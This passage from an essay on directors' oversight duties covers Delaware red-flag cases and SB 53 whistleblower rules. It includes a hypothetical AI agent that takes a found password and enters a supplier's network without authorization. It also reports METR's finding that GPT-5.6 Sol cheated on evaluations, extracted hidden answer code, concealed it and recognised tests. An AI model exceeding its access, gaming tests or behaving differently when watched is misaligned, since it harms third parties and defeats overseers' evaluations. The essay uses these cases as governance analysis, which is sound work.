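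The shareholders said that managers also counted patients whose results had not been confirmed by a second scan, and that the directors could see this in the papers they received.

| When | What the board received | What the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | A rate of 58%, which managers expected to improve as patients had their second and third scans | 58%, in calls with investors and an August press release |
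| About September 2014 | Slides comparing Roci's 63%, on mixed results, with a confirmed 70% for the rival, and another slide marked "Unconfirmed" | A rate "similar" to the rival's in September, and 67% in November |
| December 2014 | A forecast of "less than 60% (could be less than 50%)" | The earlier figures again, in an annual report that the directors signed in February 2015 |
| April 2015 | Rates from 37.1% to 53.3% for different groups of patients | 59% in a medical journal the next day, and 60% in a July share prospectus that every director signed |
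| October 2015 | A slide labelling Roci's 46% "(Unconf + Conf)" and the rival's rate "Confirmed" | 60%, in early November |

The FDA then insisted on confirmed results. On 16 November 2015 Clovis announced that the true rate might be as low as 28% to 34%, and its shares fell 70%, a loss of more than $1 billion. The company later settled an investors' lawsuit for $142 million in cash and shares and paid the securities regulator $20 million.

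Slights (2019), in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, let the red-flags claim proceed, partly because the board had followed the trial closely. Many of the directors had long experience in medicine or drug companies, the counting rule was standard in the industry, and Clovis had raised money based on this one number. He thought it reasonable to infer that the directors understood the difference between confirmed and unconfirmed results and knew that managers were ignoring it. He wrote that the slides should at least have prompted questions.

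The directors argued that they were entitled to rely on management, but Slights refused to apply section 141(e) at that stage. Directors could not reasonably trust managers' public figures if the managers' private slides contradicted them. A board with no scientists might have had a slightly better defence, though even non-scientists would have known which figure the company was promoting to investors.

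All of these are allegations. The directors disputed that the protocol required confirmation, and said the FDA had accepted unconfirmed interim results because Roci was on an accelerated track. Slights acknowledged that they might prove this later. He also warned that the shareholders might struggle to show that the board's failure caused the loss, because the drug might have failed even if its results had been reported honestly from the start.

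### Ninety-five pages of warnings at Boeing

By 2024, Boeing's board had changed greatly since shareholders sued it after the two 737 MAX crashes. To settle the case, the company agreed, among other things, to set up a safety committee and keep at least three directors with relevant expertise. The new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed safety at every meeting. Directors were supposed to receive one type of report within 24 hours of a serious incident, or as soon as practicable.

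On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX was at 15,000 feet when its door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, flew off. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts so they could replace a supplier's defective rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back or recorded their removal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft and capped production. It later alleged 97 violations of its rules.

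The shareholders devoted 95 pages of their complaint to reports that the directors had received over three years, and called nearly all of them red flags. Zurn, who had allowed the earlier Boeing case to proceed, dismissed their case on 13 August 2026.

Many of the reports were about business risk, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic and repairs to faulty parts from suppliers. Others covered debris that workers left inside aircraft, poor control of tools, and alleged retaliation against staff, but the shareholders did not show that any of these had contributed to the missing bolts.

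The reports about paperwork were more relevant. The directors had heard for years that workers were certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly. A 2023 report said that the problem had been steady since 2021 and that management's efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". The directors also knew that the FAA had sent letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The shareholders argued, partly from a later plea agreement, that the letters were about missing records of parts that workers had removed. Zurn replied that the shareholders had not shown the board knew this. She regarded the certification problem as one that management was addressing, with new training and an analysis of the causes, rather than a sign that the board should step in. She concluded that the shareholders had, at best, described yellow flags.

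The plaintiffs also claimed that the board had set production targets it knew Boeing couldn't meet safely, but Zurn found that their own complaint showed the opposite. In December 2022, for example, managers marked staffing, quality and supplies as yellow and red risks to the 737 MAX schedule and pushed the targets back by months.

More generally, she worried that the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". That seems right, because if every report of a defect could support a lawsuit, directors would be safer with fewer reports.

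Zurn's treatment of the FAA letters is less convincing. Boeing had promised prosecutors in 2021 that it would improve its compliance, and directors of such a company who hear that the FAA is investigating it can ask what the investigation is about. Under her approach, they have a red flag if they ask and learn that mechanics aren't recording which parts they remove, but only a yellow flag if they don't ask, so the rule protects less curious boards. McCormick's decision on Teligent's directors had a similar effect, and so far only *Clovis* strongly supports the opposite approach. Zurn also didn't say how many years a problem can go without improving before directors can no longer defend themselves by saying that management is working on it.

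According to Cohen and colleagues, the decision appears to narrow directors' potential liability. It gives directors a useful precedent, but most of its rules come from older cases, and the link the shareholders drew between the reports and the bolts was weak.

### What separates the cases

Clovis's slides were specific enough that a director could compare one with that month's press release and see that the numbers didn't match. Boeing's reports mostly described categories of risk, and a category such as "Production & Quality" can stay on a list for years without anyone knowing what to do about it.

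The source of a warning matters less than one might expect. Warnings in management's own slides at Clovis supported a claim, while a regulator's warning to TransUnion did not. A regulator's letter is better evidence that the company may be breaking the law, and it is harder for directors to dismiss as a matter of opinion. But it often leads to a dispute about what the law requires, in which directors may side with the company in good faith.

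Repeated warnings can help either side's case. Clovis's directors allegedly saw the same contradiction repeatedly over 16 months and did nothing, and each new slide made it harder to believe they had missed it. Boeing's directors also heard about the same problems repeatedly, but each time they heard about attempts to fix them. Before the ruling, Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described a broader theory that a company should face stiffer liability if it reforms after a disaster and then fails again. The shareholders' case still failed. A board with a bad history ought to be more alert, but because of its history, Boeing also had a safety committee and an extensive record of meetings.

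The record of a response is probably the most important difference, and the one directors control. Debevoise advises boards to document their engagement with reported risks as it happens. The record doesn't have to show that the response succeeded, and TransUnion's didn't. But minutes that show directors discussing a danger, with no sign of a later decision, may be worse for them than no minutes, because they prove the directors were warned.

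### Three warnings at an AI developer

Suppose the retired banker now sits on the safety committee of a large frontier developer that is incorporated in Delaware and subject to California's SB 53. The company and the numbers are invented, and no court has ruled on facts like these.

In March, the head of evaluations reports that a new model helped with 30 out of 1,000 requests for hacking advice, up from 20 for the previous model. The company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards at 50.

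A gap of ten in a test this size could easily be chance. A careful director would ask whether both models faced the same requests under the same conditions, and whether anyone has repeated the test. She would also ask for the scores of the last few models, since a small rise means more if it is the fourth in a row. Then she would ask what the company will do before the number reaches 50, and who will tell the committee if it does.

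Liability is very unlikely here. The score doesn't show that the company has broken a promise or a law, and Boeing's board received hundreds of pages of similarly routine news. If the banker reads it and says nothing, she has been a poor director, but she hasn't consciously disregarded her duty.

On 1 May, engineers give the model the ability to browse the internet and run programs. In its framework, the company promised to fully test the model's hacking abilities within 30 days of any such change. When the committee meets on 21 June, customers are using the model with its new tools, but the test is three weeks late because the staff were busy with another launch.

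This is a different sort of problem from the March score, because under SB 53 a large developer must follow the framework it has published. The banker should ask:

- has the general counsel said in writing whether the company is breaking the law?
- who decided to leave the new tools switched on, and did that person know the test was overdue?
- can the company restrict the tools until it has finished the test?
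- what is the new deadline, and what happens automatically if the company misses it?
- has anyone told customers or regulators that the testing is complete?

If the committee sets a new date of 5 July and the company misses that one too, the directors are still in roughly the same position as TransUnion's directors, because they responded even though the response didn't work. A court might also see a test that is three weeks late as a technical violation, like a heading in the wrong size.

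Liability might begin if the general counsel confirms that the company is violating SB 53, and the directors decide to change nothing until after the summer because a pause would reduce sales. They would then have knowingly let the company break the law for money, as the directors of Regions allegedly did. The *Clovis* problem could also arise if the company publishes a report saying that it completed every test the framework requires, and the directors approve the report knowing that this is false. Their own papers would then contradict the report.

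On 8 September, the security team confirms from its logs that one of the company's AI agents found a password during an internal task, used it to enter a supplier's network and copied files. Nobody had authorized this. The committee's chair learns of it the next morning.

Even without understanding how the agent did it, she should ask whether it has stopped and whether the same model is running anywhere else with the same access. She should also ask what the agent took, whether the supplier knows, and what the law requires the company to report and by when. Then she should ask whether the overdue test would have revealed this ability, who will investigate, and whether the investigators report to the person who ran the project. Before anyone asks to restart the agent, the board should decide what evidence it needs to see for the agent to get its access back.

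The directors' response to this intrusion matters mainly for the next one, because they can't be liable for failing to act on a warning that came after the harm. To recover the cost of the September intrusion, a shareholder would have to rely on what the directors knew in June and show that the late test was closely connected to the intrusion. A late test of the model's hacking abilities might meet that standard, but a late test about biological weapons would not.

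Now suppose the agent breaks into a hospital's network in December. In one version, the board met on 10 September, cut off the agent's internet access and hired outside investigators. The investigators found one weakness but missed another, and the board approved a restart in November. The directors are very likely safe from damages because they tried to fix the problem, even though they failed.

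In another version, the September minutes record only that the committee "noted" the incident, and the agent kept running because the company's largest customer depended on it. In December the agent used another stolen password in the same way. This claim has nearly everything that the one against Boeing lacked, because the directors received a specific, confirmed warning and did nothing, and the later harm closely resembled the earlier incident. The shareholder's main difficulty would be a question that Glasscock left open in the SolarWinds case. If the company broke no law in the September intrusion, the directors could argue that they had merely misjudged a business risk. Evidence that the company was also ignoring its framework would make that argument much harder.

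The first board's minutes can be short, for example: "The committee asked whether other agents have the same access. Management did not know. The committee directed management to suspend external access for all agents today, and to report by noon on Friday." MoFo recommends a similar summary record of questions and directions. Recording the deadline also helps the directors notice if the report is late.

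### Can a board drown its warnings in paper?

The Boeing decision could suggest an unpleasant strategy to a cynical board. Boeing's side argued in its brief that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". If routine reports of problems don't prove bad faith, managers could send the board everything, and the one page that matters would sit among hundreds about minor defects.

Burying a warning among many reports would be risky if the warning is specific. Clovis's directors had a great deal to read, but Slights thought they had probably understood the single word "Unconfirmed", because it qualified the number they cared about most. He wrote that the careful observer's gaze is "fixed on the company's mission critical regulatory issues", so directors can't easily say they missed a warning about the company's central danger because they had too much to read. Each extra report is also another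 document a shareholder can use to show what the board received.

Diluting a warning is much more likely to stop it being a red flag if the warning is vague. A sentence such as "some evaluations remain in progress" on page 140, next to a paragraph praising management's efforts, will probably never be a red flag, even if it means that nobody has tested the model for a month. Star's directors, for example, escaped liability for missing the report of Mr Qin's detention. A board that asked for unreadable papers so that it could miss things would be acting in bad faith, but to prove it a shareholder would need something like an email admitting it.

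Courts can't do much about this, because if they treated every bad result in a long report as a red flag, directors would want short reports with only good results, to the extent *Marchand* allows. A better remedy is for the board to decide what the report's summary must include before it knows the results. At an AI developer, the summary should already list unfinished tests and results close to a threshold. The board could also require it to include the subject of every letter from a regulator, every safety framework promise the company has broken, and any repair that has missed its deadline twice.

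At Boeing, the directors would have learned from such a summary what the FAA's letters were about, and perhaps that there had been no progress on the certification problem for two years. It would also have been harder for them to say later that they hadn't known, so directors who adopt the idea give up some of the legal protection that comes from not having read the papers.

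## What must a board do with a whistleblower's report?

Relying on management is hardest to justify when an employee tells the board that management's account is wrong. Directors normally ask managers whether a warning is serious, but this warning may accuse those same managers. If directors accept the chief executive's assessment of a complaint about him, they are relying on someone whose reliability is in doubt.

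Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on statements from officers or employees, and nothing in its text ranks a chief executive's statement above an engineer's. A director who has contradictory statements from the two can't rely on both.

The employee may also be wrong. An engineer who saw a test fail may not know that it passed when another team repeated it, or he may be angry about losing an argument over research priorities. Directors who believed every complaint would soon be doing management's job. They need a way to find out what happened without relying on the word of either the employee or management.

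Directors also have to hear about the complaint. According to the 2021 Boeing decision, the company's employees had no channel for taking safety complaints to the board. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, senior staff took complaints about the chief executive straight to directors.

### The director who was told to mind her business

eXp World Holdings sells homes through agents who are independent contractors. An agent who recruits another gets a share of what the recruit earns, and so do people further up the chain. In McCormick (2026), in *Los Angeles City Employees’ Retirement System v. Sanford*, a shareholder alleges that two top agents drugged and raped other agents at company events for years. The two men's sales also allegedly raised the pay of Glenn Sanford, eXp's founder, chief executive and chairman. The following is the shareholder's account, and no court has tested it at trial.

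In September 2020 an agent wrote on Facebook that someone had drugged her at a recruiting event. The post went viral, and seven other women replied that they had been victims at eXp events. The company ended one man's contract that month but kept paying him his share of revenue. The other man stayed because a colleague had threatened to leave with about a fifth of eXp's agents if both men went. In October another agent sent an eleven-page memo describing at least seven incidents to three executives, one of whom was a director. In November the chair of the audit committee asked at a meeting whether anyone knew of material allegations of discrimination. Sanford, the general counsel and another director all said they didn't.

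One director tried to make the board act. By April 2022, twenty agents had told her about assaults. She consulted the company's outside lawyers, who recommended an independent investigation. She passed their advice on to the other directors with her own proposals, including a confidential hotline for agents as well as staff. She warned that people would see an internal inquiry as foxes guarding a hen house. The board adopted none of her proposals and put five employees in charge of an inquiry. At least two of the five had helped reject a request from one of the women that the man she accused stop earning money from her sales.

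Other directors told the whistleblower at least twice to mind her own business. Sanford predicted that any newspaper story would blow over in three to five days. A fellow director and the general counsel told the whistleblower that she was now on "whistleblower status" and should expect a backlash. A board committee then decided not to nominate her for re-election, although the company had earlier asked her to stay.

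The company's records also understated the warning. One woman had written to several directors that a date-rape drug was part of eXp's culture. Two weeks later, managers on the compliance committee recorded her complaint as a "Policy Exception Request". The minutes mentioned that she said she had been drugged at a conference, and that the accused man had once offered her a date-rape drug, and they noted the money he might lose. But they omitted what she had written about sexual abuse and the company's culture, so a director who read only the minutes could have missed that she was warning about more than her own case.

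Four agents sued in February 2023. The next day eXp suspended the second man, whose right to his share of revenue had become permanent a few days earlier.

In January 2026 McCormick let the red-flags claim against the directors proceed. She also allowed a claim that Sanford was disloyal because he covered up the reports and helped oust the director who had raised them.

McCormick thought the woman's email was specific enough to be a red flag, since it named people and events, though the directors had argued that it was too vague. She added that a board that found it vague "might consider asking for more detail". This remark is less forgiving than her ruling on Teligent or Zurn's on Boeing, which both left directors better off for not having asked what a regulator's letter meant. She made it only in passing, and the eXp directors had conceded that they knew of the misconduct by April 2022.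 But it is especially useful for employees' reports, because a frightened employee's first message is often short.

She also refused to assume that the directors hadn't heard about the assaults just because the minutes didn't mention them. The whistleblower had allegedly described them at two board meetings.

The directors said they had responded by ending one contract, holding an inquiry and eventually suspending the second man. McCormick called these steps so weak that they suggested bad faith. She noted that the board of McDonald's, by contrast, had acted within a month of learning about harassment, with a new hotline, new training and advice from a specialist organisation. In another case, a board fixed unlawful billing within months of learning of a whistleblower's lawsuit. The camera maker GoPro recalled a faulty product days after videos of the fault appeared online.

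A poorly designed inquiry alone would probably not have led the court to rule against eXp's directors, because TransUnion's board was also far from perfect and won. The alleged delay of almost two years and the concealment were decisive.

The ruling may not settle the question. Another judge of the same court had decided in *Credit Glory* that an officer's sexual harassment was a matter for employment law. *When Does an Officer’s Sexual Harassment of Employees Constitute a Fiduciary Breach?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) says this leaves the law unsettled. *Exec Harassment Derivative ‘Earthquake’ Meets Delaware Justices* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the *Credit Glory* appeal to Delaware's Supreme Court could resolve the split. But that dispute is about harassment, and it would be odd to treat an engineer's report of a safety law violation as a private employment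 matter.

The eXp defendants didn't dispute that the misconduct was a central compliance risk, and drugging people is a crime. An AI developer's directors would have a better argument if the reported danger involved no violation of law, as in SolarWinds.

### Enron's lawyers find nothing to investigate

Hiring outside lawyers doesn't guarantee an independent inquiry. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, wrote to Kenneth Lay, its chairman and newly returned chief executive, that she feared the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She was mainly worried about partnerships connected to the finance chief, which Enron was using to keep losses out of its accounts.

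Watkins advised Lay not to use Vinson & Elkins, Enron's usual law firm, because it had worked on some of the deals, but he used it anyway. Enron and the firm agreed that the lawyers would not second-guess the accounting advice of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, or examine the transactions in detail. The lawyers interviewed a few people, mostly Enron executives. They reported in October that the facts didn't justify a wider independent investigation, and Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

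A special committee of Enron's board later concluded that the inquiry's scope and methods had largely determined its result. The committee found the worst problems by reviewing the transactions with accountants, a step Enron had told its lawyers not to take.

An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. Its usual law firm might consider whether an engineer's complaint about test results deserves a full investigation, while assuming the results are correct. The lawyers could do careful work and still learn nothing about whether the engineer was right.

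### Who may report under SB 53, and who must hear

While Enron was deciding what to do about Watkins, a lawyer advised the company that Texas law didn't protect corporate whistleblowers. Congress changed that with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars public companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders. It also requires the audit committee of every listed company to set up a channel for accounting complaints, which employees can use anonymously.

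Such a channel would have let Watkins go around Lay, but it is for accounting complaints, and an engineer's discovery that a model can help someone build a weapon isn't one. A developer with no listed securities doesn't have to provide the channel. At eXp, which is listed, company policy required employees to report bad financial reporting but not other wrongdoing.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) comes closer to what is needed for AI safety complaints, because it requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel for safety reports.

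Only a "covered employee" has the right to use it, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A member of the evaluation team should qualify, but a researcher who trains models might not, even though he could be the first to notice a problem. eXp's anonymous email system had the same weakness, because it was for employees, while most of the people at risk were contractors.

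According to Plural Policy's digest of the bill, the employee must believe in good faith that the company has violated the law or that its activities create "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee doesn't have to prove either. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident of certain kinds causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to one person at a time may not pose a catastrophic risk under this definition, however many people it harms in total.

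The employee can report anonymously. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update her monthly on its investigation and give officers and directors quarterly summaries of reports and responses. If she accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with them. This exception would have let the company withhold complaints about Sanford from Sanford, but it doesn't stop an accused executive from pressuring a subordinate who writes the summary.

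Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies tell employees about their rights. For directors, the most important part is the quarterly report. It puts complaints in the board's papers, where a shareholder who inspects the records can find them, and makes it harder for directors to say that nobody told them. But three months is a long wait at a company that might release a model in the meantime, and the law lets the company choose who investigates.

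The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers far more people but doesn't require a regular report to the board. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley tried to fast-track the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in September 2026, but it was still pending in Congress in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

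| Rules | Who may report | About what | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees with responsibility for critical safety risks at large frontier developers | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law | Provide an anonymous channel, update the reporter monthly, and inform officers and directors quarterly, except those accused |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of listed companies | Accounting, accounting controls and auditing | Have the audit committee set up procedures for complaints, including anonymous ones |
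| EU directive | Workers, former workers and contractors, usually at organisations with at least 50 workers | Breaches of EU law in many fields, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Acknowledge the report within seven days, have an impartial person follow it up, and respond within about three months |
| Federal AI bill (pending) | Employees, former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a specific danger to the public | Not retaliate |

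### Is a quiet hotline good news?

Research on ordinary companies suggests that a director shouldn't be pleased if her first quarterly summary under SB 53 shows no complaints.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million reports that employees of American public companies made through a large hotline provider. An increase of one standard deviation in employees' use of their company's hotline, a fairly large difference between companies, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

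Those figures are good evidence against treating a high number of complaints as a sign of a bad company, but they don't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Employees are more likely to report problems to managers they trust, and such managers may run a better company anyway. Most complaints in these systems also concern ordinary workplace misconduct, so the study can't show how well a hotline detects a rare and catastrophic danger.

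The number can also be low because the channel doesn't work. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, sent inquiries to the hotlines of nearly 250 companies and ran into obstacles, such as disconnected phone lines, at about a fifth of them. At eXp, few agents had heard of the anonymous email system, and those who knew about it said they didn't trust it. A director can check whether reports get through by sending a harmless test report herself and seeing whether it reaches the committee. To find out whether employees know about the channel and trust it, she would have to ask them.

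### When the warning is public

In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that whistleblower laws were little help because the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. Among other things, they asked for a way to raise concerns anonymously with a company's board.

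Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a board can at least try to find out if it reviews the firing of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern before the firing takes effect.

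Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew much more attention. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current employees agreed with him. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Lawmakers who questioned OpenAI that week seemed to be responding to Coxon, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

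No director of either company could plausibly claim to have missed this, but the posts were mostly about where the industry was heading. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about what the pressure to race would do later. A Delaware court would probably treat the posts as public information about a danger, like news of falling house prices in the Citigroup case, rather than as evidence of wrongdoing inside the company.

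The Facebook post at eXp, by contrast, was specific. It concerned a crime at a company event, and other women supported it, but it was unclear whether any director had seen it. The defendants argued that directors can't follow every agent's social media, and McCormick agreed in general. She still found it hard to believe that nobody had told any director about this post, especially since the company ended the man's contract that month.

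A public warning is therefore most likely to put a board on notice if it makes a specific claim about the company and the directors probably heard it. Directors can ask questions long before they are on notice. Mint reports that Coxon also said AI models routinely recognise when someone is testing them. If a developer's own models do this, they might behave better in tests than in real use, which would make the evaluation results in the board's papers less reassuring than they look. A director could ask the head of evaluations how often the models recognise a test. Anthropic's directors could ask Hubinger what the missing plan is for, and when the company will need it.

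The answers might turn a vague warning into a red flag, and some lawyers would give that as a reason not to ask. But directors who want to know about dangers should go further and offer departing researchers a private talk with a non-executive director. Coxon trained models, so he may not have been a covered employee under SB 53, and his concerns might never have reached the board through the statutory channel.

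### An engineer writes to the committee

At the banker's company, the head of evaluations reported in March that a new model had helped with 30 of 1,000 hacking requests, below the threshold of 50 for stronger safeguards. Suppose an engineer on her team then writes to the safety committee that the true number is 55. He says the team threw out 25 successes as scoring errors after seeing the total. The head of evaluations replies that the model's advice in those 25 cases looked convincing but wouldn't have worked.

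The banker can't tell from two emails who is right. No law requires everything described below, but doing it would avoid the main mistakes made at eXp and Enron.

On the first day, the committee's chair should order staff to preserve the test records. She should also ask management to delay the release until someone has checked the 25 cases, or to apply the stronger safeguards if customers already have the model. If the engineer is wrong, the company will have lost only a few weeks.

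The investigator shouldn't report to anyone accused in the complaint or anyone who approved the disputed result. MoFo says the board's role is to ensure a credible fact-finding process, not to act as trial counsel. A memo on eXp published by Mondaq recommends independent investigations, often with outside lawyers, when serious allegations are credible. Lawyers alone can't settle a dispute about how a test was scored, so this committee also needs someone who knows how to build such tests. Most complaints don't need such an elaborate investigation. An internal auditor can look into a report that a form was late, for example.

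Some companies might have an ethics board receive whistleblowers' reports first and pass them to the company board's risk committee, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest in *How to design an AI ethics board*. They find the idea very promising, but warn that it only works if employees trust the ethics board, and that it could easily make things worse.

The committee should write the investigators' instructions itself, and the first question should be whether the engineer's claim is true. The investigators need the full record of all 1,000 attempts, the messages in which the team discussed the 25 cases, and interviews without a manager in the room. They should also be free to widen the inquiry, because if the team dropped results from this test, it may have dropped them from earlier ones. eXp's directors allegedly knew that dozens of people had taken part in the assaults, but ended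 one man's contract without trying to identify the rest.

The full report should go directly to the committee. The head of evaluations may add comments but not edit it. If the engineer had accused the chief executive, the chief executive should not receive the complaint or decide who does, and the chair should make sure that the chief executive's subordinates don't write the summary.

The engineer is hard to protect. Perhaps four people knew about the 25 cases, so his colleagues could guess who wrote to the board even if he hadn't signed his name. The committee should forbid attempts to identify him, but it shouldn't depend on secrecy. It could require its own approval before anyone dismisses him, demotes him or cuts his pay over the next year, and it could give him the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. Directors who join in retaliation, as Sanford allegedly did, may expose themselves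 to a new claim.

Suppose the outside tester tries the advice in the 25 disputed cases, and it works in three of them. The correct score is 33, so the engineer was mostly wrong. The committee can close the question of the score once he has seen the finding and had a chance to respond, since he may know something the tester missed. The committee should still protect him, because he reported honestly and the score did need correcting.

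But the inquiry has also shown that the team can discard results after seeing the total. The committee should keep that part open until the company has a written rule about exclusions and somebody outside the team has confirmed that the next test followed it. The committee shouldn't close it just because the engineer resigns or management says the problem is fixed. The minutes should record why the committee closed each part.

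If the advice had worked in 21 of the 25 cases, the score would be 51. The company would then have to apply the stronger safeguards it promised in its framework, and the directors could no longer rely on the original report from the head of evaluations.

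## How can directors without technical training check claims about AI safety?

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, tried in June to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It got three estimates and considered none of them robust.

METR calls this measure a 50% time horizon. It gives a model software tasks, estimates how long a skilled person would need for each, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running. A model might take only minutes to finish a task that would take a skilled person 11 hours.

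In METR's testing, GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task didn't allow. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The test result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
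|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given, because METR doesn't trust its tasks at this length |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and attempts. The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

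Reporting only one figure from a result like this would mislead the banker, even if the figure were accurate. Suppose her safety committee gets such a result for its own company's model, and the slide says only "Time horizon: 11.3 hours". She looks up rival models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, so she concludes that the model is nothing special. If the slide had instead given the equally accurate figure of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, she would have thought the model was far ahead of its rivals and might have voted to delay it.

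There is no obviously correct way to score the cheating. Counting it as failure makes sense if the board wants to know how much honest work the model can do. But a model that gets at a test's hidden files has shown some skill at getting into places it shouldn't, which a safety committee may care about more. Counting it as success overstates the model's ability, because stealing the answer to a week-long task doesn't take a week's worth of skill. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

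The banker could have found all this out with a few questions:

- did this number depend on a choice about scoring, and what would it be under the other choices?
- how wide is the range around it?
- do the people who ran the test think it is reliable enough for this decision?
- if we ignored this number, what else would tell us whether the model is dangerous?

A former finance chief would ask much the same about a profit figure that depended on when the company recorded its sales. The last question is the most useful one here. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art and didn't reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. A director who asked would learn that METR based this reassuring conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, rather than on the number on the slide.

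### What a reassuring result can hide

A model may fail a hacking test because it cannot hack, or because the testers did not draw out its full ability, which researchers call under-elicitation. Better instructions, better tools or removing the model's safeguards can raise its score. Passing the test without cheating shows that the model can do the task, but failing is much weaker evidence that it cannot. Directors should therefore question claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability more closely than claims that it has one.

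METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to a "railfree" version of the model, the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's guide to setting up the software through which the model uses tools. Testers without this access might have recorded lower scores for the model and not known why.

The number of attempts testers allow matters more than a lay director might expect. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack 5% of the time. If testers allow one attempt per exercise, the slide will show 5%, but a criminal who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The banker could also ask whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped improving their setup. If they were, nobody has found the model's limit.

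Models can also recognise a test and behave differently, as Coxon warned. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the environment it was being tested in. Testers can look for this in the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. A director can ask whether the model behaved better when those notes mentioned a test. This check can miss cases, since a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

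METR found the model's bad behaviour partly reassuring. The model cheated and concealed what it had done, but it did so fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company then shared with METR. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because that model could have learned to avoid detection, even though the drop would look like progress on a chart for directors. A director who sees a sudden fall in incidents should ask whether the company changed the model's training or the monitoring, and whether anyone has planted fake incidents to check that the monitoring still catches them.

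Omissions are the hardest to notice. The German plausibility check would catch a conclusion that contradicts the findings, but not a finding that nobody wrote down. Clovis's directors at least had the word "Unconfirmed" on a slide to alert them. To spot omissions, the committee can get the list of planned tests before anyone has results and compare it with the final report. If the plan lists nine tests and the report covers seven, the banker can ask about the missing two without understanding any of the tests.

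### How often do directors push back?

Researchers rarely get to see what happens in a boardroom. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, got hold of detailed minutes from companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. According to NBER's *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), a summary of the paper, they had a year of minutes for each company from 2007 to 2009, with everything the directors said. The minutes covered 155 board meetings, 247 committee meetings and 2,459 decisions or updates. (The summary counts nine companies, while the authors' own post counts eleven.)

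Management presented the board with a single option on 99% of the issues. Directors disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time and asked for more information on 8% of issues. But in 63% of meetings, boards asked for information, took an initiative or voted differently from the chief executive at least once. The low rate of disagreement may partly reflect proposals that chief executives dropped because they expected to lose.

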